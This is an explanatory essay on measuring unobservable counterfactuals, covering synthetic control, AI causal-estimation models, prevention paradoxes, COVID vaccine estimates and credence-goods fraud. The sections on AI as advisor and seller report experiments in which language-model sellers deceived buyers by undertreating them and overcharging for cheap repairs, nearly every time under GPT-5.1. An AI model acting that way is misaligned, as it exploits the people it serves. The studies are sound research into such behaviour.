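Many social goods are shared by a whole country, and a government can't run a randomized trial of two constitutions on one country. It can compare its country with similar ones, but usually none is similar enough. In 2003 the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced synthetic control, a method that builds a comparison country out of several real ones.

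Suppose country A makes election day a public holiday before its 2020 election. Countries B and C vote in the same years and have no such holiday. Researchers look for the weighted average of turnout in B and C that best matches A's turnout before the change, which in this example is one quarter B and three quarters C.

| Election | Country with the holiday | B | C | ¼ B + ¾ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
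| 2012 | 60% | 72% | 56% | 60% |
| 2016 | 58% | 64% | 56% | 58% |
| 2020 | 57% | 60% | 52% | 54% |

Turnout fell by a point after the holiday began, so a simple comparison of before and after would call the policy a failure. The synthetic country's turnout fell by 4 points, which suggests that the holiday raised turnout by 3 points. With more countries, the estimated effect in year *t* is

*Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*Y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*Y*₂ₜ + ...),

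where *Y*ₜ is the outcome in the country that changed its policy, *Y*₁ₜ, *Y*₂ₜ and so on are the outcomes in the others, and the weights *w* are zero or more and add up to 1.

The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* lists conditions for using the method. The policy must not affect the comparison countries, so the estimate would be wrong if the holiday inspired a voting campaign in country C. The country under study must fall within the range of the comparison countries. If its turnout had been 80 percent in 2012, no mix of 72 and 56 could have matched it. The relationship between the outcome and the characteristics used for matching should also be roughly linear, because a mix of a very rich country and a very poor one may not behave like a country in the middle.

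Even a comparison that matches perfectly before the change can be wrong afterward. If the 2020 election was also unusually close, the estimated effect of the holiday would include voters who came out because of the close race. Researchers can apply the same procedure to countries that changed nothing. If it finds "effects" of 3 points there too, the original estimate is weak evidence that the holiday raised turnout. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) warns that applying the method mechanically, without regard to context, can produce misleading estimates.

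Synthetic control cannot be used when a change reaches every country at once, because it needs unaffected countries for comparison. No group of countries went without the internet while otherwise developing normally, so anyone estimating its effect on trust worldwide has to compare the present with the past and assume that little else changed.

### AI models that estimate causal effects

Most policies aren't tested in an experiment, so researchers often use records of who happened to receive what. They adjust for the characteristics in the records and assume unconfoundedness (also called ignorability), which is the first assumption behind the surrogate index. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, point out that this assumption can't be tested in practice. In the clinic's case, it would fail if fitness affected both who signed up and who recovered but wasn't recorded.

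Since 2025, researchers have trained AI models to do this kind of analysis on any table of data. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, built one of the first. They began with a large collection of real and synthetic tables and turned each into an imaginary study:

1. Choose some columns as people's characteristics and two others as their expected outcomes with and without a treatment.
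2. Use a random function of the characteristics to decide who gets the treatment.
3. Hide the outcome that each person did not get.
4. Train the model to predict the expected outcomes from what remains.

After training on many such tables, the model can estimate effects in a new one within seconds. Balazadeh and colleagues tested it on 310 datasets with known effects, and it had the best average rank at estimating how effects differ between people. These tests also relied on simulation, because the effect on each person is known only when the people are simulated.

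CausalPFN's training tables all satisfy ignorability. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a wider range of imaginary worlds, including some in which a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. The model can't determine the effect in such cases, but in tests it gave suitably uncertain answers. Robertson and colleagues caution that its performance on real data depends critically on how well the imaginary worlds capture the complexity of the real one.

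Independent tests have been less encouraging. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated two medical studies from real patient records and made sure that ignorability held. With 1,000 patients, CausalPFN's 95 percent intervals contained the true average effect only 54 percent of the time in one study and 68 percent in the other. A standard method using logistic regression, a much older and simpler model, reached about 95 percent in both. In the first study, CausalPFN's intervals contained the true effect less often as the number of patients grew, because they narrowed while its estimates stayed about 3 percentage points away from the true effect of 6.

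*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared CausalPFN, Do-PFN and a third model, CausalFM, on the same simulated worlds while changing which variables the models were given. None of the three was consistently best, and most of the methods tested made much larger errors when a factor affecting both treatment and outcome was hidden. In three of the four main settings, the lowest error came from combining an ordinary prediction model with a causal procedure that the researchers had chosen to suit the available variables.

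Jung and colleagues also tested the models on data from real people in randomized trials of unemployment bonuses. They had the models estimate the bonus's effect on earnings from before it was offered, which must be zero because a bonus can't change the past. In the Illinois trial, Do-PFN's average squared error was nearly 80 times CausalFM's. Passing this test shows only that a model doesn't find an effect where there is none, and its estimates of real effects may still be wrong.

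Newer models are designed for harder versions of the task. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) extends the approach to records that follow the same units over time, as national statistics do. *IV-ICL* (2026) gives a range for the effect instead of a single number.

Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, address the missing column by showing their model both outcomes for each simulated person, so that it can learn how the two are linked. This improved its accuracy in most tests. Most earlier models in effect treat a person's two outcomes as independent. In the back-pain trial, that would put the share harmed at 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, halfway between the bounds. Danisman and colleagues consider independence implausible, and they are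 surely right, since a generally healthy patient is more likely to recover whether or not they take the course. But they acknowledge that the link cannot be learned from real data. If their model estimated that the course harmed 8 percent of patients, that figure would depend partly on how its developers had simulated patients.

### Whether a good simulator would solve the problem

A simulator can run the same world twice. One example is the strategy game that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to study "if" questions. With an equally good simulator of a real country, it might seem that officials could see what would otherwise have happened.

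Today's simulated people are far from good enough, as Wang's tests on European survey questions showed. But suppose two excellent future simulators both correctly predict 57 percent turnout in the country with the election holiday. Without the holiday, one predicts 54 percent and the other 57. The first prediction implies that the holiday raised turnout by three percentage points, and the second implies that it had no effect. The 2020 election results can't show which is right. Stith and colleagues state more generally that different processes can produce identical observations and still imply different effects, however much data researchers collect.

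Researchers can choose between the simulators by testing them elsewhere. If other countries introduced the holiday in randomly chosen regions, and the first simulator predicted the results before anyone saw them, officials would have good reason to believe its figure of 54 percent. Gordon and colleagues' model of advertising earned trust by predicting the results of real experiments. This is Holland's scientific solution on a larger scale, since it assumes that the untested case works like the tested ones. Holland grants that scientists can never be certain of such assumptions, but says science has progressed very far by relying on them.

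However, experiments can check only part of what a simulator predicts, because they measure average effects. Two simulators could both predict the 60 and 50 percent in the back-pain trial, while one predicts that the treatment harms no patients and the other that it harms 40 in every 100. Balazadeh and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they tried to correct CausalPFN's overconfidence. They couldn't compare its predicted effects with true ones in real data, so they adjusted it according to how well it predicted people's actual outcomes.

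Errors in estimating what would otherwise have happened also become more dangerous when someone has a reason to look for them. Suppose a government uses a simulator to predict how many of a job center's clients would have found work anyway, then pays the center for each client who finds work beyond that number. The center can earn more by helping people or by recruiting clients whose chances the simulator underestimates. The second strategy may be cheaper, and the payment records would look the same either way.

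An observer who knew every fact about the past and present could work out what would have happened to Ana without the course, provided that those facts fully determined who recovers and enough similar patients had gone without it. If recovery also depends on chance, even complete knowledge of Ana would give only a probability. Better records and models can therefore remove much of the difficulty where cases repeat, as in medicine and job training. They help least with events that happened once, such as the founding of a country's first central bank, because the observer would have no close match to learn from and would have to trust a theory of how countries work.

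## Averted harms and the credit given to prevention

The missing comparison is a bigger problem for prevention than for most policies, because the benefits of prevention are all harms that did not happen. People use "prevention paradox" to describe two separate problems that follow from this, and often confuse them.

### Two prevention paradoxes

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can arise among the many people at low risk rather than the few at high risk. The best way to reduce the disease may then be a measure that covers everyone but helps each person very little. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 adults, doctors can give high-risk residents a drug that cuts their risk of a heart attack by a fifth, or bakers can put less salt in the bread, which cuts everyone's risk by a tenth.

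| | High risk | Low risk | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a heart attack in ten years | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Heart attacks with no action | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Prevented by the drug | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Prevented by the bread | 50 | 90 | 140 |

The bread prevents more heart attacks, but it lowers a low-risk resident's chance of having one only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Of every 1,000 low-risk residents, one avoids a heart attack and the other 999 eat blander bread for ten years without benefit. Nobody can tell which 90 people avoided a heart attack because of the bread. By Lehr's rule, a ten-year trial on low-risk people would need about 150,000 in each group, which is more people than the town has.

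John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, tells of an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's reasoning, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after boy-racers instead. John doesn't think this resistance is simply irrational. People have good reason both to help those in the greatest danger and to prevent as much illness as possible, and the two aims can conflict. In the example, the drug gives each patient a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding a heart attack, ten times the chance that the bread gives a low-risk resident.

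John also asks whether doctors can measure a person's risk the way they measure blood pressure. The 1 percent in the table describes a group. If the town's doctors also sorted people by smoking, the same resident's risk might be 0.5 percent or 3 percent.

In everyday debate, the "prevention paradox" usually means that successful prevention makes the threat look exaggerated. Suppose a town thinks its river would flood the streets either in half of all years or in one year out of twenty, and considers the two equally likely. If it does nothing and a year passes without a flood, it should lower the probability of the worse case from 50 to 34 percent, since a dry year is more likely when floods are rare. If it first builds a wall that stops every flood, the streets will stay dry in either case, so the probability should remain at 50 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to take the dry streets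 as proof that the wall was a waste of money or that the town needed it.

A flood wall is one of the few kinds of prevention whose effect is easy to see, because anyone can check how high the river rose against it.

### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1950 might have subtracted 50 from 0 and got −50. Governments and companies spent many billions of dollars on repairs in the late 1990s, and January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or experts had exaggerated the danger.

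Skeptics of the Y2K repairs point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrected products that international suppliers had shipped. If so, those countries are a poor guide to what would have happened without the repairs.

Software is unusual because engineers can observe what happens both with and without a repair. They can copy an unrepaired program, set the clock forward and watch what it does, which is how many companies found their faults. This identifies the programs that would have failed, but the harm would have depended on how people responded. Staff might have corrected one fault in an afternoon, while another might have stopped a company's payroll for weeks. The repairs may well have prevented serious failures, even though companies also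 wasted money on systems whose faults would have been harmless.

### How many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated 14.4 million between December 2020 and December 2021. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025). The newer estimate is about a sixth of the earlier one, even though it covers the period up to October 2024 (HealthDay, 2025).

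Watson and colleagues modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories. They adjusted each country's transmission rate over time until the deaths in the model matched the reported ones. Then they removed the vaccines, ran the model again with the same transmission rates, and counted the extra deaths.

Keeping the transmission rates the same is a strong assumption. Many rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated, and the model assumes they would have done so even without vaccines. Governments would probably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Fewer people would then have died than in the model, but schools would have been closed and people would have lost work. Watson and colleagues made no adjustment for this because they considered such reactions too difficult to predict. They acknowledge that their estimates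 depend heavily on what they assume would have happened without vaccines, and that this makes the vaccines look most effective in countries that reopened as they vaccinated.

The estimate of deaths averted also depends on the choice of death records. Many countries record only a fraction of their COVID-19 deaths, so the researchers fitted the model to excess deaths as well, the number above what would be normal for the period. This raised the estimate from 14.4 million to 19.8 million, well outside the first figure's 95 percent interval of 13.7 to 15.9 million. The interval covers uncertainty within the model, but not about which records and assumptions to use.

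A simplified formula shows how two careful teams could end up so far apart:

deaths averted = infections without vaccines × share of infections that kill × share of those deaths that vaccines prevent.

Suppose one team's value for each of the three factors is 56 percent of the other's. No single difference would be shocking, but 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 is about 0.18, which turns 14.4 million deaths into 2.5 million. These are not the teams' actual inputs, and Watson and colleagues' model is much more complicated, but small disagreements multiply in the same way.

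Ioannidis told the trade publication *Infectious Disease Special Edition*, in the article on EATG's site, that researchers in 2021 had overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, underestimated how much it waned, and used less credible estimates of how often infections kill. Watson and colleagues assumed that the risk of death at a given age was the same in every country, and found that a higher risk would raise their estimate. They also had to assume how well each vaccine worked against the delta variant.

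Vaccine effectiveness alone probably can't explain the gap. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* (2025) cites an analysis of 50 studies in which the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were 84 to 86 percent effective at preventing hospitalization in adults. The paper says this protection later fell to between 50 and 80 percent. Even a fall from 85 to 50 percent would reduce averted deaths by only about 40 percent. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of them would have died.

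Both teams agree that the vaccines saved more than a million lives, and the National Academy of Medicine cites both when it states that the vaccines saved millions. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the people saved were aged 60 or over. Deaths from COVID-19 did not follow Rose's pattern because they were so concentrated among older people.

The gap between the estimates hardly matters for some decisions. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, used Watson and colleagues' model to calculate that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop and deliver, and returned between $59.70 and $809 for every dollar. They estimated that vaccination added 353 million years of life, 24 times Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate of 14.8 million. The two teams disagree about both how many people the vaccines saved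 and how long those people had left to live. Benjamin and colleagues used the average life expectancy for each age group, which works out at about 18 more years per person saved, while Ioannidis and colleagues' figures imply about 6. But dividing Benjamin and colleagues' lowest estimate of the benefits, $4.82 trillion, by 24 still leaves about $200 billion, or two and a half times the cost. A government could therefore use either team's figures to decide whether to fund vaccines in the next pandemic, but the difference between them would matter more if it were deciding how much to pay for a slightly better vaccine.

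### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians have less reason to prevent disasters if voters give them no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters give that credit, using county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They compared changes in each county's vote with changes in federal spending there on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control, over the previous three years.

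Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, and Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". The estimate for preparedness is precise enough to rule out a reward even a fifth as large as the one for relief.

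Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Counties that received 1 percent more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered about 0.105 percent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so spending 1 percent more on preparedness, or $6.7 million, saved $49.4 million. That is $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle. A levee keeps working after that, though it wears out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. They put the total at about $15 per dollar, assuming 6 percent wear and 4 percent interest a year.

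Politicians and journalists usually quote that figure with too little caution. The standard error implies a range from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects. Even $3 would be a good return, yet the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election and only 5 cents before the 2004 election.

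Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may undervalue preparedness because they can't see how bad a disaster would have been without it. Preparedness may also go unrewarded because its benefits are diffuse. In their data, voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, gained no detectable votes even though everyone could see it.

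Later surveys suggest that voters do care about prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave $48 million to preparedness, compared with the roughly $3 million it would have received at the federal government's spending ratio between 1985 and 2010.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Before defining either term, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30 percent mentioned prevention while 33 percent mentioned relief. When they described governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending, increasing prevention spending improved a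 governor's support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did.

In March 2026 Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* presented this as evidence that people vote for candidates who favor prevention. But the governors were imaginary, and supporting one had no consequences for respondents. The referendums that Gilens and colleagues collected are better evidence of how people vote. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of 11 measures on disaster prevention (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. With so few measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference, but voters aren't hostile to paying for prevention.

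Both sets of findings can be true. In a survey or a vote on a ballot measure, people learn about the spending from the question itself and then give their opinion of it. In a presidential election, voters have to find out about a new levee for themselves, remember it and weigh it against everything else the president has done. Disaster relief is easier to notice because it comes with news coverage and sometimes a check. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation, and add that officials may not publicize prevention because they wrongly believe voters don't want it.

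In 2006 Californians approved Proposition 1E, which provided $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64 percent of the vote. The two teams interpret this result differently. Gilens and colleagues treat it as a sign of real support, since a poll two weeks earlier had found similar backing. Healy and Malhotra stress that experts had warned about the levees for some time, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Katrina may have substituted for the comparison Californians lacked by showing them what happens to a city when its levees fail.

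That kind of lesson may not last. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although some of the drop is due to the change in the question.

Publicity might lead voters to reward prevention even without a disaster. In the late 1990s a federal program called Project Impact gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to the Democrats, who then held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. A better test would be to tell randomly chosen voters what their own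 officials had spent on prevention and see whether those officials did better at the next election.

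## Services whose quality the buyer cannot check

A mechanic who replaces a brake pump can usually tell whether the old one still worked. The driver can't, even after getting home safely, because the car might have stopped just as well with the old pump. Nobody knows what would have happened without most levees and vaccines, but here the mechanic does know, and also profits from selling the repair.

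Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can judge before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as repairs and medical treatment, whose quality or necessity the buyer can't judge even afterward. One service can belong to all three categories. A patient can see at once whether a dentist's office is clean, learns within a week whether the tooth still hurts, and may never find out whether it needed the filling.

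### Three kinds of fraud

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways an expert can cheat. Overtreatment is providing an expensive treatment when a cheap one would be enough. Undertreatment is providing a cheap treatment when the buyer needs an expensive one. Overcharging is providing a cheap treatment and billing for an expensive one.

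| | Minor problem | Major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap treatment | solved | not solved |
| Expensive treatment | solved | solved |

A patient may need an operation or only a course of tablets, and may be given either. The patient is satisfied in three of these four cases, the exception being when they needed the operation and got tablets. A patient who recovers after an operation may have needed it, or tablets might have worked equally well. Recovery rates are therefore a poor indicator of good care, because a clinic that operated on everyone would have an excellent recovery rate.

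Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major operations. This may be because surgeons overtreat people who can't judge their advice, or because doctors and their families are healthier or more wary of surgery.

### When lying pays

Suppose a boiler has either a minor fault, which costs the seller $20 to fix, or a major one, which costs $60. The major repair fixes either fault. A working boiler is worth $100 to its owner. The seller charges $60 for the minor repair and $80 for the major one.

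| What the seller does | Seller's profit | If the fault is minor | If the fault is major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor repair, charges $60 | $40 | honest | undertreatment |
| Minor repair, charges $80 | $60 | overcharging | undertreatment, at the higher price |
| Major repair, charges $80 | $20 | overtreatment | honest |

The profit doesn't depend on what the boiler needs. A seller who cares only about money will always do the minor repair and charge $80.

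Liability means that the seller must fix the problem. It prevents undertreatment, because the owner can point to a boiler that still doesn't work, but the seller can still overcharge for a minor fault. Verifiability means that the buyer can see what the seller did, for example by keeping the replaced part. It prevents overcharging, but at these prices the seller earns $40 from a minor repair and only $20 from a major one, and so will undertreat. If the prices were $40 and $90, the seller would earn $20 and $30, and would overtreat. At $60 and $100 the seller earns $40 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong repair.

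Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market can give every buyer the right treatment if buyers all have the same chance of a major problem and value a solution equally, if anyone who gets a diagnosis must buy the treatment from the same seller, and if either liability or verifiability holds. With verifiability, buyers can work out from the price list which repair a seller would rather sell, so sellers do best with prices that earn the same profit on minor and major repairs. With liability, buyers expect to pay the higher price whatever the fault, and go ahead only if the repair is worth that much to them. Buyers with a minor fault then pay for more work than they get, but no parts or labor are wasted.

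The proof for verifiability also assumes that sellers are honest when lying gains them nothing, and that buyers know what each repair costs the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the assumption about costs very strong, and few people who need a mechanic would know those costs.

### Testing the theory in a laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions on 936 students in 16 versions of such a market. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds, with costs and values in the same proportions as in the boiler example. Anyone who didn't trade received a small fixed payment. In the simplest versions, a computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

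| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of major problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | impossible |

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough. Verifiability failed because it depends on sellers earning the same profit on both treatments, and they set such prices only about 4 percent of the time. The most popular prices were the equivalent of $60 and $80, which split the gains evenly between the buyer and an honest seller but made undertreatment more profitable. Without liability, buyers would have earned more on average by never trading. Even when neither rule applied, however, more than a quarter of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while about as many always provided the cheap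 one.

Verifiability looked more useful when buyers could choose among the four sellers. The market then achieved 34 percent of the possible gains with verifiability and 13 percent without it. When buyers could also recognize sellers from earlier rounds, the figures were 46 and 14 percent. Markets with liability still did far better, achieving at least 88 percent in every version with competition.

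Liability is harder to enforce outside the laboratory. If a boiler stays cold after a repair, that is good evidence against the repairer. But some patients stay ill even after the right treatment, so continuing illness doesn't prove that the doctor undertreated them.

### Dentists and computer shops

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had decay that had not gone past the enamel, and four reference dentists agreed that he didn't need a filling. Fifty of the 180, or 28 percent, recommended fillings, at an average cost of about $550. They proposed one to six fillings each, in 13 different teeth overall.

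That much disagreement suggests that some of the dentists were bad at reading X-rays rather than dishonest. But dentists with empty schedules were more likely to recommend fillings. For each additional day that a patient had to wait for an appointment, the chance of unnecessary treatment was more than one percentage point lower. Dentists may have recommended unnecessary treatment because they had free time, although worse dentists may also attract fewer patients.

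Computer repair gives clearer evidence that money matters. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter report an experiment in which undercover customers took computers to repair shops. The customers visited 61 Austrian shops with computers that all had the same faulty memory module, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). Half the customers said they had insurance for the repair, and their repairs cost 80 percent more, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Insurance can't change what a computer needs, so the extra money paid for unnecessary work or for work the shops didn't do.

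### AI as a second opinion

A language model can give a patient a second opinion for almost nothing before they agree to any treatment. If its developer has no financial ties to dentists, using the model also separates advice from sales, as many countries do by banning doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe.

Earlier experiments suggest that a patient's knowledge greatly affects treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues describe studies in Chinese hospitals, where doctors received kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to test patients who complained of flu-like symptoms 64 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of the time if the patients showed they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. Knowledge about antibiotics applies to almost anyone with flu, whereas a dental patient needs to know about one particular tooth. In some visits, the Swiss test patient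 mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online service for another diagnosis, but this made no significant difference to how often dentists recommended fillings.

However, the patient told the dentists that he hadn't received the online diagnosis yet. The experiment therefore tested whether the prospect of a second opinion deters dentists, not whether having one helps patients. Someone who already had an accurate AI reading of the X-ray could have refused the fillings. But a correct diagnosis may not be enough. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment on repairs in which customers' ability to diagnose the fault themselves didn't improve their outcomes, while online ratings did.

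Improving the experts' own tools may help buyers less. In an experiment reported in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), experts consistently invested too little in such tools. In the theoretical model of *Doing Less for More* (2025), better diagnosis can even lead experts to deliberately undertreat more often.

An AI system's advice is also a credence good, and users will discover some of its mistakes much more easily than others. A patient whom it wrongly tells to skip a filling will eventually have a toothache, but one who gets a filling they didn't need will feel fine and may be grateful. A developer who trained the system on patients' feedback would hear about missed problems but rarely about unnecessary treatments, so the system could drift toward overtreatment without anyone intending it.

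### AI as the seller

Erlei had American participants buy from either human sellers or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, in a one-round version of the same market. Erlei instructed the model to maximize the seller's earnings. With neither liability nor verifiability, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, compared with 44 to 50 percent for the AI, depending on what data it had received. Markets with human sellers achieved 61 percent of the maximum possible income, and those with AI sellers about 38 percent. With liability, both achieved about 84 percent, but in two of the three AI versions the sellers earned more than twice as much as human sellers.

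In one version, Erlei gave the model records of 300 choices by human buyers. Under verifiability, the model then set prices that earned it the same profit on both treatments, as sellers should according to the theory, and it attracted as many buyers as human sellers did. But it gave all of them the cheap treatment, even though treating them honestly would have earned it just as much. Equal profits protect buyers only if sellers prefer honesty when it costs them nothing.

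Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to the model and choose its goal, and most did. When buyers could see the goal, the share who chose an AI seller with selfish instructions fell from 53 to 11 percent, and the share who chose one instructed to maximize the joint earnings of buyer and seller rose from 20 to 58 percent. Total income reached 74 percent of the maximum, up from 52 percent when the goals were hidden. Disclosure worked because the researchers guaranteed that it was true. Ordinary customers would need someone to inspect a company's instructions to its AI system and check that the system follows them.

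In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei and Meub used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both buyers and sellers. Over 16 rounds with competition and neither rule, sellers with no stated goal undertreated nearly 100 percent of major problems when buyers couldn't recognize individual sellers from round to round, and 87 percent when they could. The corresponding rates for students in the 2011 experiment were 73 and 64 percent. When the instructions told the AI sellers to care only about fairness or about joint earnings, the rate fell to between 2 and 6 percent. The AI buyers gave sellers little reason to be honest, because they looked for low prices and ignored which treatment those prices made more profitable for the seller.

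These experiments show that an instruction the buyer never sees can greatly change how often a seller cheats. One sentence was enough to change GPT-5.1 from a seller that almost always cheated to one that rarely did. The experiments can't show how often a chatbot would mislead a real patient. The prompts told the model to act as a participant and find a strategy, and called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", so it may have responded as if cheating were part of a game.

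### Unequal knowledge and the unseen alternative

Much of the difficulty with credence goods is practical, because it comes from unequal knowledge. The boiler's owner doesn't know which fault it had, but the repairer does, and an independent mechanic or a good AI system with the right sensor readings could find out. An observer who knew every fact about the boiler would catch all three kinds of fraud.

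Sometimes even the expert selling a service doesn't know whether the buyer needs it. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) finds, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that buyers get the right service less often and trade less when sellers are unsure of the diagnosis. Better diagnostic tools would reduce this uncertainty, but even a perfect diagnosis can't show for certain how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

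An AI system could therefore give a patient nearly as much knowledge as the best dentists have, but it could not remove the uncertainty that even they face about a single case. With that knowledge, the Swiss test patient could have turned down as many as six fillings, even though no dentist could have promised him that the decay would never spread.

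## Contestedness: goods that cannot be measured without a value judgment

A good is contested when people disagree about what it consists of, even if they agree on the facts. For example, two people may agree on everything that happened in someone's life but disagree about whether it went well, only because they differ over what makes a life good. By contrast, dentists who disagree about a filling usually agree on what a healthy tooth is.

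### Gallie's conditions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and a third for spin. There are no points and no judges. The champions are whoever plays best, and each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that their team does. One team always has the largest following, but the other teams' supporters go on believing that theirs are the true champions.

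Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. Applying it to something is a form of praise.
2. The thing it praises has several parts.
3. People can rank the importance of those parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. Changing circumstances can alter what counts as an example, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
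6. All sides trace their use to a shared exemplar, such as an admired early team.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

The first five conditions define the concept, and Gallie adds the last two to distinguish real disputes from confused ones. His examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, though he admits none fits the conditions perfectly. He thinks no argument can settle such disputes, but that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them.

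Wellbeing easily meets the first five conditions. The exemplar is harder to find, because no single life serves as everyone's model. The nearest thing is a set of easy cases. Almost everyone agrees that a healthy child with loving parents is doing better than a sick and neglected one, and the rival accounts of wellbeing are all attempts to explain why.

### Ignorance, vagueness and ambiguity

Many disputes look like disagreements about values but can be settled in other ways. Suppose two friends in a museum disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera. The problem is ignorance, and a chemist can settle it. If they disagree about whether a guard who is 178 centimeters tall counts as tall, the problem is vagueness, and they can draw a line at 180 without either of them giving up anything important. If they argue about whether their city has a good football team because one means soccer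 and the other American football, the problem is ambiguity, and using two words ends the argument. But when they disagree about whether a neat row of bricks is a work of art, knowing who put the bricks there and why doesn't settle it, because one friend cares most about skill and the other about ideas.

A critic could say that this last dispute also comes from ambiguity. Perhaps one skittles team wants to bowl fast and another wants to bowl straight, and they think they are rivals only because both use the word "champions". Gallie replies that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same exemplar. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, argues that other readers have wrongly played down this condition, and that Gallie's theory is correct once the condition is given its proper place.

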